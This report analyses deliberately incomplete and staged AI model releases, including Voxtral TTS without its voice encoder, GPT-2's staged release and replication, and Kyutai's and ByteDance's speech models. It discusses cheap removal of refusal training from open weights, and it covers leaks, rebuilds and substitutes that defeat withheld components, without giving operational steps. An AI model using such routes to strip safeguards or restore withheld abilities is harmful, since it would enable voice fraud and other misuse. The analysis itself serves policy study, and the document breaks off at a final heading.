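# Deliberately incomplete model releases as friction against misuse

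## What a model release contains and why parts are left out

In March 2026 the French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS, a model that turns text into speech and can imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. The publicly downloadable version lacks the component that processes these recordings, so people who run it on their own machines can use only the built-in voices. vLLM's set-up guide for the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists this among the known limitations.

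Developers usually share an AI model either by keeping it on their own servers and letting people send it requests, or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, even if its code and data aren't public. An incomplete release, such as Voxtral TTS, omits, disables, locks or gates a part that some or all uses of the model require. Some developers do this hoping to add friction, meaning extra time, money or skill that makes misuse harder but not impossible.

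### The parts of a release

Two papers cover most of what a developer might release. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains what a user can do with access to each component.

The weights are the most important part of a release, but a user also needs the architecture, the code that specifies how the model's layers connect. With both, anyone can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) using very little computing power. Without the weights, a user has to train a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost everyone has to wait for somebody else to supply the weights.

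The tokenizer converts text, sound or images into the numbered units a model processes, and converts the output back. The numbering is arbitrary, and the weights work only with the numbering used in training. Someone who has the weights but no tokenizer can't prepare usable input for the model or read its output. Neither inventory lists the tokenizer separately, perhaps because developers rarely think of withholding it.

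Models that handle sound or images also need an encoder, which converts raw input such as a recording into the model's internal form, and a decoder, which converts that form back. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the technical paper on Mistral's model, shows how they fit together:

- The encoder divides a reference recording into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame with 37 tokens, one for the content of the speech and 36 for its sound.
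- The main network takes in those tokens along with the text and generates new tokens for speech in the same voice.
- The decoder turns the new tokens into an audible waveform.

The model needs its decoder to produce any sound. Without the encoder, it can still produce speech, but only in voices the developer has already encoded. This makes the encoder tempting to leave out, because doing so blocks one worrying use, cloning new voices, and preserves the ordinary ones.

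Inference code loads the weights and produces outputs from them. Without it, a user cannot run the model straight away, but the obstacle is small. Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that other developers can easily write their own, or get a language model to write it, and that the replacement need not match the original. Language models have since become much better at programming. *The Model Openness Framework* leaves inference code out of its minimum class, the set of components it treats as enough to study, modify and build on a model.

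Training code implements the process that produced the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody else can reproduce the model from scratch without this code and the training data. People can still run and fine-tune the model without them. According to Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, frontier training is non-deterministic, so even repeating the process with the same code and data would produce different weights.

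The base checkpoint is the model after its main training but before the developer trained it to act as an assistant and refuse requests. Most people who want a chatbot never need it. Without it, researchers cannot compare the model before and after the later training, and anyone who wants a version that doesn't refuse has to undo the refusals in the finished model.

A release can also include documentation: the technical report, the evaluation results, and the "cards" that describe the model and its data. The model runs without documentation, but the user loses information about how well it performs, what went into it and how the developer built it. Build details matter to anyone trying to recreate a missing part. Some of this know-how is never written down, and Seger and colleagues list the tacit knowledge of a laboratory's engineers as a separate component.

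### From hosted access to full openness

Bengio and colleagues order the options for sharing a model from least to most open. In the first, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. The next is hosted access through an application, such as Midjourney's image generator, followed by access through a programming interface (an API), and then an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. In the remaining three options, the developer publishes the weights. The first of these leaves out the training code and data, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The second releases weights, code and data under a licence that restricts their use, and the third releases all of them with no restrictions on use.

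An incomplete release can sit at two points on this range at once. Voxtral TTS is open-weight for its preset voices but a hosted product for new ones. In its launch announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), Mistral invites customers to record a voice of their own in its online studio. Such cases are better described by the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which covers which asset the developer releases, who can have it, for what purposes, and how access changes over time. Leaving out an encoder or the code restricts the asset. A gate, meaning a condition on access such as accepting terms, manual approval or proof of identity, restricts who can have it. In a staged release, access changes over time as the developer publishes larger or more open versions and observes what happens in between.

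Nearly every open-weight model is incomplete by a strict standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that developers often describe a release as open when they have shared only the weights. *The Model Openness Framework* requires an open licence for every component, even in its lowest class, so Voxtral's ban on commercial use would disqualify it whether or not the release included the encoder. But withholding training data or training code does little to hinder misuse, because nobody needs them to run a model. An omission adds friction when the missing part is something a user needs for the task at hand.

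### Why publication is permanent

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once people have copied the files. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else kept or uploaded elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues mention peer-to-peer sharing as one way copies spread over the developer's objections.

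The developer also cannot observe what people do with their copies of the model or make them install a fix. Seger and colleagues add that a malicious user who relies on a flaw has good reason to refuse the fix.

The best argument for leaving a part out at the start is probably that the developer can publish it later if the worry turns out to be unfounded, but can't recall it once it is released. The developer loses this option if a copy of the missing part, such as an encoder, gets out. Meanwhile, anyone who has the published parts can work on replacing the missing one for as long as they like, unobserved.

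### How friction should work, and how it fails

Leaving parts out of a release is meant to stop opportunistic users, who misuse only what is easy to obtain and so should give up when parts are missing. It should only delay determined users, who will spend the time and money needed to get past the obstacle.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release policy mathematically and includes a comparison of open weights with default safeguards and open weights with hardly any. The safeguards reduce opportunistic misuse from *m* to (1 − δ)*m*, where δ is the fraction they deter. They also reduce the protection that legitimate defenders get from the released model by a fraction *f*, because friction hinders legitimate use too. Commey assumes the safeguards make no difference to sophisticated adversaries, who can remove them. The analysis is about removable safeguards, but it applies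 reasonably well to missing parts. Leaving a part out looks worthwhile when δ is large and *f* is small, and it only delays determined users.

That delay ends when the missing part, or something as good, becomes available. There are three routes:

- **Leak:** someone who has the part passes it on. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and by Seger and colleagues' account they were on the open internet a week later.
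- **Rebuild:** someone recreates the part, by training a new component or writing new code. This tends to get cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, and about $450,000 for an equally powerful model by September 2022.
- **Substitute:** another model does the same job, and the missing part stops mattering. Kyutai (2025), a Paris laboratory, published a speech model in July of that year without its voice-cloning component. The substitute came from Kyutai itself: Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page presents a smaller model, released in January 2026, that copies a voice from any recording when a user runs it locally.

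Commey's list of routes is longer and includes theft, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and access bought through intermediaries. Most of these are forms of the three above. Bought access is the exception, because the buyer can use a part without holding it.

The routes run in parallel, and a determined user needs only the fastest. Commey's model assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, independent of the others, so the rates add up. If a leak, a rebuild and a substitute would each take two years on average as the only route, the average wait with all three open is eight months. Real routes are less regular and less independent than this, but an estimate based only on the most obvious route will usually be too long.

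One person who restores a missing part can make it available to everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model with its safeguards removed can reach many users once it is shared, and a restored part spreads in the same way. If a determined user rebuilds an encoder and posts it, opportunistic users only have to download it, and most of the deterrence is lost. Much therefore depends on whether the first person to rebuild the part publishes it. If an adequate substitute is already available on the day of release, leaving the part out achieves nothing, although the release then also adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

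### Refusal training and data filtering

Refusal training is another way to make an open-weight model safer, and it is easy to confuse with omitting parts of the release. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, but the user receives every part, and the harmful knowledge is still in the weights. Zingg and colleagues report that adversaries can cheaply remove this training from open weights.

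Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, but they caution that it may also damage useful abilities.

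When a developer leaves part of a model out of a release, the model's ability remains intact in the published weights, and supplying the missing part restores it fully. A model trained on filtered data has no such part to supply, so an attacker has to teach it the material that was filtered out.

Omission may well be the weaker choice where filtering is possible, but it is hard to see how filtering would work for voice cloning. Each of Voxtral's training examples pairs a reference recording with a passage of speech to generate, so the model produces every voice, including the presets, by following a reference. A developer could not filter that ability out of the training data and still have a speech model of this design. It can instead leave the encoder out of the release and continue to sell the full ability through its own service.

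### Mixed motives

That last possibility makes these cases hard to interpret. Mistral's announcement gives no reason for limiting the open version to a few reference voices, but it does list a price for the hosted version, $0.016 per thousand characters. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, a trade-press report, notes that the licence for earlier Voxtral models permitted commercial use and the licence for this one does not. These facts fit a company protecting a product, but they are also compatible with worry about voice fraud, since either motive would lead to the same download.

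Other developers have given their reasons explicitly. Kyutai wrote in 2025 that it held back voice cloning "to prevent abuse", and says on the model's project page that it wants people's voices to be "only cloned consensually". ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, withheld the encoder of its MegaTTS 3 speech model "for security issues". A stated reason may not be the real one. Seger and colleagues describe large laboratories restricting access out of both competitive concern and fear of misuse. Zingg and colleagues point out a further motive for withholding training data, which is that publishing it makes it easier for others to find copyrighted or personal material in it and sue.

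Outsiders can rarely tell which motive weighed most, so for each case below, this report gives the developer's stated reason or notes that it gave none. Whether there is a stated reason affects what counts as failure. Kyutai said the omission from its 2025 model was meant to prevent voice cloning, so it has failed if people clone voices with the model anyway. Mistral gave no reason for withholding its encoder. If the encoder became public, outsiders could not tell whether a safety measure had failed or a product had lost its protection.

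## Releasing the weights in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can hold part of it back temporarily. According to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between the stages of a release is for researching harms and watching what malicious users do. In the original form of staged release, the developer trains one design at several sizes and publishes the smallest first. It observes what people do with that version while selected researchers study the larger ones in private. If nothing alarming turns up, it publishes the next size and repeats the process; otherwise it can stop.

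The pauses are useful only if the developer can learn something during them that would change its decision. It has to see how people are using the released version, which is hard once they run it on their own machines. It also needs some way to predict how people would misuse the larger model, because a small model may be too weak to attract the same misuse. Research partners can help by testing the withheld model itself. The developer also has to know how close others are to publishing an equivalent, since that would end the delay.

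### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a passage for a page or more, often coherently, though a good sample usually took a few tries. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's researchers worried that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. They withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, but published a model about 8% of the size, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

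The announcement gave no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it started using the term "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treats the staged release as a revision of the original stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, presents staging as the plan from February onwards.

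| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of generated text |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and a document describing the model's biases |

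These are OpenAI's later figures. It first announced the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and some accounts still use those numbers.

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something comparable. It also considered how much human effort each size needed to produce coherent text, how soon others might publish a replica, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

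It also began sharing the two larger models with outside partners, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how easily AI-generated text fools readers, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether its output stays detectable after fine-tuning. According to Solaiman and colleagues, partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used it through a secure interface, or did both, and the terms took extensive negotiation.

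OpenAI looked for misuse of the published versions by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. Solaiman and colleagues sort potential misusers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. The first two groups often discuss their plans in public, but the third doesn't, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to countering that group. The pauses between releases could therefore reveal misuse by the first two groups, but finding none on the forums was only weak evidence that the third wasn't misusing the models.

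In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, although some new evidence favored withholding it. Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible when a person had selected the best samples, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious in general. But it had also seen useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and no clear misuse. Nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, and two other groups, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, were also withholding their larger models. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this.

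Before the final decision on GPT-2, Cornell ran a new survey, this time with generated samples that nobody had picked by hand. Readers gave the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, and did so even though its partners at Middlebury had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

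The argument from the small gap is reasonable when judging marginal risk, but staging itself helps make the gap small. By November, the full model's nearest rival in the survey was one OpenAI had released three months earlier. A developer that compares each stage only with the one before can end up releasing a model it would not have released all at once. Tse and colleagues warn of a similar effect across successive models, where the total risk can grow substantially even though each release looks acceptable by itself, and they advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

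Defenders gained better detectors during the nine months. The simple detector from May recognised unrestricted output from the largest model with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The November detector reached about 95%. OpenAI didn't consider that accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

### The Brown University replication

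By November, a full-size model had been publicly available for more than two months. In late August 2019, shortly after the 774-million-parameter release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University and released its weights. Two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling had done the work.

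The team estimated that the computing time would have cost about $50,000 on a commercial cloud, though Google supplied it through a research programme. They noted that slower methods would have been considerably cheaper. Their model and OpenAI's had similar perplexities on most of the test datasets. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite the same as how convincing people find its writing. Still, scores that close give little reason to expect a spammer would have noticed the difference.

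The Brown team wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and that they wanted to show it wasn't. They reasoned that if two students could replicate it, so could many other people, and publishing one more copy would add little danger. They also believed that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

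OpenAI acknowledged in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It aimed to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to do. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich had announced that he would publish a replica, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

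For part of the nine months, the public had no full-size model largely because several groups capable of building one chose not to share theirs. This kind of delay is fragile because it ends when one capable group decides to share its model. GPT-2's lasted about six months from the announcement, and the remaining two months or more of staging did not delay anyone content with a close equivalent.

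OpenAI finished the sequence anyway. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had already told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of handling high-stakes work, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. The February post had also called the decision an experiment and said that OpenAI wasn't sure it was right, which suggests that this reasoning was not an excuse made up after the replication.

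Outside opinion was split along the same line. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the intention but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Staging had some success as a norm, since other laboratories copied it. But a norm can spread whether or not the delay keeps anything from misusers, so its adoption is little evidence that the delay created friction.

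Staged release worked as friction only while the model was expensive to replicate, and publishing the method made replication cheaper. OpenAI had withheld the dataset and the training code, but it had described the data well enough for the Brown team to assemble a similar collection. The team adapted its code from the public code for Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, which were withholding their own largest model at the time. OpenAI's omission of its code was thus easier to get around because another group had published its own. The main remaining obstacle was the cost of computing.

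Solaiman and colleagues drew much the same conclusion. They wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, it could no longer rely on obscurity, because motivated people could replicate the results whatever it decided. Keeping the paper secret might have gained some time, but probably not much, because a competent group could have guessed that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of OpenAI's earlier GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

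The economics of staged release look better for a leading model today, because few organisations could afford to repeat the training run and none could do it during a pause of a few weeks. Such a pause is more likely to fail because the weights leak or because people can use another model instead.

### Hosted access before weights

Current guidance still recommends releasing in stages, but with a single model instead of a small model followed by a larger one. The developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later. This fixes a weakness of the GPT-2 plan, because the developer can see the requests people send to a hosted model, close an abuser's account and withdraw the model.

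*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends staged release for any open-weight model that would be near, at or above the frontier, meaning the capability of the strongest existing models. The developer should withhold the weights until the model has been in closed or controlled use for "a sufficient time period" without substantial harm emerging. During that time, the developer should have people attack the model to find its dangerous abilities, and it should release the weights only when it is confident enough in how it is managing the risks. Models above the frontier should get the longest and deepest evaluation because they are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that take time to discover.

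Barrett and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which offered its Grok-1 model as a hosted service in 2023 and published the weights in 2024. They say they don't know what safety testing xAI did in between, so the example shows only that hosting and release happened in the right order. A company that hosted a model for commercial reasons and published its weights when a better one was ready would follow the same order.

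Özcan and colleagues also argue for a tiered approach to releasing powerful models, and object to treating openness as a goal in itself where nobody has established the conditions for doing it safely. The most detailed account of what each tier is for comes from a developer. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Mira Murati's AI company published in July 2026, proposes the following stages:

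- Trusted defenders get early use of the hosted model, so that they can find and patch weaknesses before attackers have it. The company compares this to the private warning that a software maker gets before a security flaw becomes public.
- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and build protective tools from it.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals.
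- The public gets monitored access, which gives the developer a chance to spot patterns of misuse before it gives up control.

The developer can then publish the weights, but Thinking Machines doesn't treat this last step as automatic. Each step should depend on what the developer has learned about the model and how well prepared defenders are. The steps also have to be quick, because lessons about defending against one model go out of date as stronger ones appear.

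Thinking Machines didn't put its own first model, Inkling, through these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's full weights were available at its launch in July, and that those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing. Both were out by the end of the month. This fits the company's position that staging is for models that would add danger. Four outside organisations had tested Inkling before release. Thinking Machines had also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more capable on dangerous tasks than open-weight models people could already download.

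Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, build the same distinction into their framework, which sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and its developer can publish the weights at once, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones release. The yellow zone, between them, calls for a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers, approval for particular uses, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to release the weights. They also set lower thresholds for open-weight models, because an ability that would be tolerable in a hosted model, where the developer can intervene, may be too dangerous in one that anyone can download.

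Tse and colleagues' worked example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically for these tasks, and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened hosted access, and Tse and colleagues write that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

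Two weeks is a short time to learn much about a model's effects on society. Solaiman estimated in 2023 that substantial research into them takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. The pause is more plausible as a head start for defenders, who could use the model to look for holes in their own software, although many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a patch. Z.ai also named the length of the pause in advance. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the weights would follow two weeks after launch. Z.ai could still have cancelled their release, but a public date makes that awkward. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes their approach as permanent and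 Z.ai's guardrails as temporary.

During a hosted stage, the developer sees only what people attempt under its filters, through accounts it can close. Anyone with a serious plan to misuse the model can wait for the download, especially if they know the date. Testing a deliberately weakened copy therefore matters more than a few weeks of hosted use without incident. Tse and colleagues consider such testing necessary before any open-weight release, and ask developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it.

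None of this guidance includes a stopping rule. Barrett and colleagues don't define a sufficient period, and the zones proposed by Tse and colleagues depend on an overall judgement. Thinking Machines lists what it hasn't settled, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should halt the process, and plans to publish criteria later. OpenAI had no fixed threshold in 2019 either. Without one, a developer can interpret nearly any result as grounds to continue, and outsiders have trouble telling a real checkpoint from a postponed launch.

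A hosted stage also ends early if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, somebody leaked them after 12 days, which is shorter than the 14-day pause Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3.

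## Speech models released without the voice encoder

A developer can release almost all of a speech model at launch and withhold only the voice encoder, which lets the model imitate a person from a short recording. ByteDance did this with MegaTTS 3 in March 2025, Kyutai with Kyutai TTS in July 2025, and Mistral with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, but only with voices the developer has prepared.

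### How a speech model copies a voice

These models can imitate a person without being trained on that person's voice. They continue from a recording of the person in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text in the same style. Mistral's technical paper, *Voxtral TTS*, describes the steps in detail.

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, 24,000 per second in Voxtral's case. That is far too many for a large network to process one at a time, so the encoder condenses them first. It divides the recording into frames of 80 milliseconds, each covering 1,920 measurements, and reduces each frame to 292 numbers. It then rounds these numbers to a limited set of values, which gives the tokens:

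- 256 of the numbers together become one "semantic" token, chosen from 8,192 possibilities. Mistral trained this token to follow the output of a speech recogniser, so that it would carry the words.
- Each of the other 36 numbers becomes an "acoustic" token with 21 possible levels. These carry the sound of the voice.

Each second of speech has 12.5 frames of 37 tokens, which makes 462.5 tokens per second, or 4,625 for a ten-second recording. The semantic token holds 13 bits, since it has 8,192 (2¹³) possible values, and the acoustic tokens hold about 158 bits in total. That makes 171 bits per frame, or roughly 2,140 bits per second. In *Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs*, a conference talk about Voxtral, the Mistral scientist Samuel Humeau (2026) put a standard MP3 file at 200,000 bits per second and the words alone of his own speech at about 15. The tokens therefore hold about 1% as much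 data as the MP3 but more than 100 times as much as the words, and most of it describes how the speaker sounds.

The main network receives the tokens from the recording, followed by the text to be spoken. It combines the 37 tokens of each frame into a single input, so a ten-second recording takes up 125 positions instead of 4,625. It then generates speech one frame at a time. For each frame, the main network produces the semantic token, and a smaller network computes the 36 acoustic values in eight rounds of refinement. The finished frame becomes input for the next one. The decoder reverses the encoder's steps to turn the frames into sound.

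This works even for speakers who were not in the training data, because the network learned to follow whatever reference comes first. The weights therefore contain no list of permitted voices.

### What stops working without the encoder

A preset voice is a recording that the developer has already put through the encoder. Mistral did this for a small set of speakers and published the results as files next to the weights. Hugging Face's *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, a page for a compressed copy of the public model, lists 20 presets of 50 to 200 kilobytes each, across nine languages. When a user picks one, the program loads the file and the rest of the model runs as usual. Because the encoder's work is already done, the user loses no speed or quality without it.

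Cloning a voice from a new recording requires the encoder. According to the guide from vLLM, a program for running models, supplying a recording produces an error message about the encoder weights missing from the open version. The code for cloning is in place, and the main network would accept tokens for any voice, but the user has no ordinary way to find out which tokens correspond to the voice in the recording. Guessing them isn't feasible, because a single frame has about 10⁵¹ possible values.

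The missing encoder is a small part of the model. Mistral lists a main network of 3.4 billion parameters, an acoustic network of 390 million, and a codec (the encoder and decoder together) of 300 million. It calls the codec symmetric, and the technical paper describes the decoder as the encoder in reverse. If the encoder and decoder are the same size, the encoder has about 150 million of the model's 4.09 billion parameters, or just under 4%.

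Without that 4%, users lose voice cloning, the ability where Voxtral had the larger lead over a competitor in Mistral's own tests. Native speakers compared Voxtral with Flash v2.5, a model from the speech company ElevenLabs, without knowing which was which. They preferred Voxtral in 58.3% of comparisons when both models used preset voices, and in 68.4% when both had to clone a voice. The cloning test used only two well-known speakers per language.

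### Three ways to supply new voices

The three developers took different approaches to people with a legitimate reason to want a new voice.

| | MegaTTS 3 | Kyutai TTS | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Withheld part | Audio encoder | Separate network that summarises a voice | Audio encoder |
| Recording required | Under 24 seconds, for submitted clips | 10 seconds | 3 to 30 seconds |
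| How to get a new voice | Submit a clip for review | Donate a voice to the public collection | Use Mistral's hosted service |
| Who can then use it | Anyone | Anyone | The customer |

**ByteDance reviewed recordings.** According to its page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, ByteDance's MegaTTS 3 was released on 22 March 2025, and its main network has 0.45 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Voxtral's. MegaTTS 3 represents a voice as "latents", files of numbers that do the same job as Voxtral's tokens. ByteDance published latents for a set of ready-made voices and invited people to upload other clips to a queue. If it found a clip "free from safety issues", it would add the latents to the shared folder. ByteDance described the project as mainly academic and offered the queue for datasets that researchers needed for evaluation.

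Manual review is slow, and ByteDance promised only to act as soon as possible. It also didn't publish its criteria. A reviewer might recognise a politician or a film star, but has little chance of knowing whether an unknown speaker agreed to the upload. That gap is serious if the aim is to prevent fraud against private individuals, such as a caller posing as somebody's daughter.

**Kyutai asked for donations.** Kyutai TTS 1.6B has 1.8 billion parameters, despite its name. Its codec, Mimi, runs at 12.5 frames per second, the same rate as Voxtral's, but uses up to 32 tokens per frame. Both halves of Mimi are public. The voice comes from a separate network, which condenses a ten-second sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. The main network uses this embedding as it generates speech. According to Kyutai, the result matches the speaker's intonation and mannerisms,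 as well as the quality of the recording.

Kyutai withheld only that separate network and instead published embeddings for what it described as hundreds of voices. Some of the voices came from existing research datasets, and others from volunteers who recorded themselves for a donation project that began in June 2025. Kyutai released the donated voices under CC0, a licence that waives the donor's rights over the material as far as the law allows.

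Releasing the model with donated voices and no voice encoder fits Kyutai's stated aim of cloning people only with their consent, but donors consent to very broad use. In its *Terms of Use* for the project, Kyutai warns them that it cannot control how others use the data after release. Anyone who downloads the model can make a donor's voice say anything. Donors have agreed to give up the protection that the missing encoder gives other people.

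**Mistral sells voice cloning as a hosted service.** According to Mistral, customers can upload a voice sample to its studio or send it through the API. A minute of speech costs less than two cents, so the price is unlikely to deter a fraudster. The friction has to come from running the model on Mistral's servers, where the company can investigate suspicious use and close an account. Its launch announcement doesn't mention any check that the person in the recording has agreed.

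Mistral's arrangement is the least open of the three, but it may serve some legitimate users best. Someone who is losing their voice to an illness and wants a synthetic copy would have to make that copy public under ByteDance's or Kyutai's scheme, but not under Mistral's. But they have to send their recording to a company's servers and depend on the company to keep the service running. Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Voxtral TTS*, marks it as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and directs users to a successor, which Mistral also offers with preset or cloned voices.

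### Mistral's reason

Mistral's technical paper, like its announcement, doesn't explain why the encoder is missing. The abstract advertises voice cloning from three seconds of audio and announces the release of the weights, but doesn't mention that the released weights don't support cloning.

At the end of his talk, shortly after the release, Humeau explained why Mistral had withheld the encoder. During the talk, he had cloned voices on stage, including his own, and remarked on how easy it was becoming to impersonate someone. When an audience member asked whether the encoder was open too, Humeau replied that there was "a small asterisk". He said the encoder was the only thing users lacked for cloning their own voices, and that for now Mistral provided that feature only as a proprietary service. The reason, he said, was that "we just didn't want to give everybody the ability to clone any voice".

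Mistral's omission of the voice encoder has a stated safety purpose, though the statement comes from one employee answering a question. The omission has failed at that purpose if people clone voices with the downloaded model.

Commercial motives probably mattered as well. In a podcast interview for the launch, which newsmode's *Mistral* reproduces, a host brought up cloning a famous person's voice. Pavan Kumar Reddy, who leads Mistral's audio research, answered that the main use was giving each business a voice to suit its brand and safety needs. Companies will pay for that service, and a free encoder would let others offer it too, although the model's non-commercial licence would limit them. In the same interview, Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample said he didn't want the best models to exist only "behind closed doors". He was talking about openness in general and didn't mention the encoder.

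Evidence of how strictly Mistral checks the voices its customers upload would help distinguish the two motives. A company worried mainly about impersonation would have reason to check consent carefully even when that cost it sales.

### Why Kyutai didn't use a watermark

The obvious alternative is to publish the whole model and watermark its output with a faint, ideally inaudible signal that a detector can find later. This would leave legitimate users with every feature and help a bank or newspaper recognise a recording as synthetic, but it wouldn't stop anyone from cloning a voice.

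Kyutai gives two reasons for rejecting watermarking in the model card, the document that accompanies the download. One is that users of an open-source model can easily deactivate the watermark. The step that adds it runs on the user's machine, so the developer can't enforce it. The other is that watermarks are fragile. In Kyutai's early experiments, a single round of compression by a modern codec removed every watermark that existing speech models used. Kyutai writes that it preferred to restrict cloning to precomputed voices.

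The first reason is strong against any watermark that separate code adds at the end. It wouldn't apply in the same way to a model trained to produce marked speech directly, because there would be no separate step to switch off. The second reason would still apply if the mark didn't survive compression. It is also plausible, because a codec saves space by discarding whatever isn't needed to reproduce speech, and that can easily include an inaudible signal. But Kyutai gives no figures and doesn't name the systems it tested, and later watermarks may be sturdier.

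Omission also stops working once someone publishes a replacement encoder, because anyone can then use it to clone voices, and the recordings carry no watermark. With a watermark, each person who wants unmarked audio has to remove it or find software that does, and those who don't bother still leave a trace. A developer could combine the two methods, but Kyutai evidently thought a watermark would add too little to be worth including.

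### What legitimate users lose

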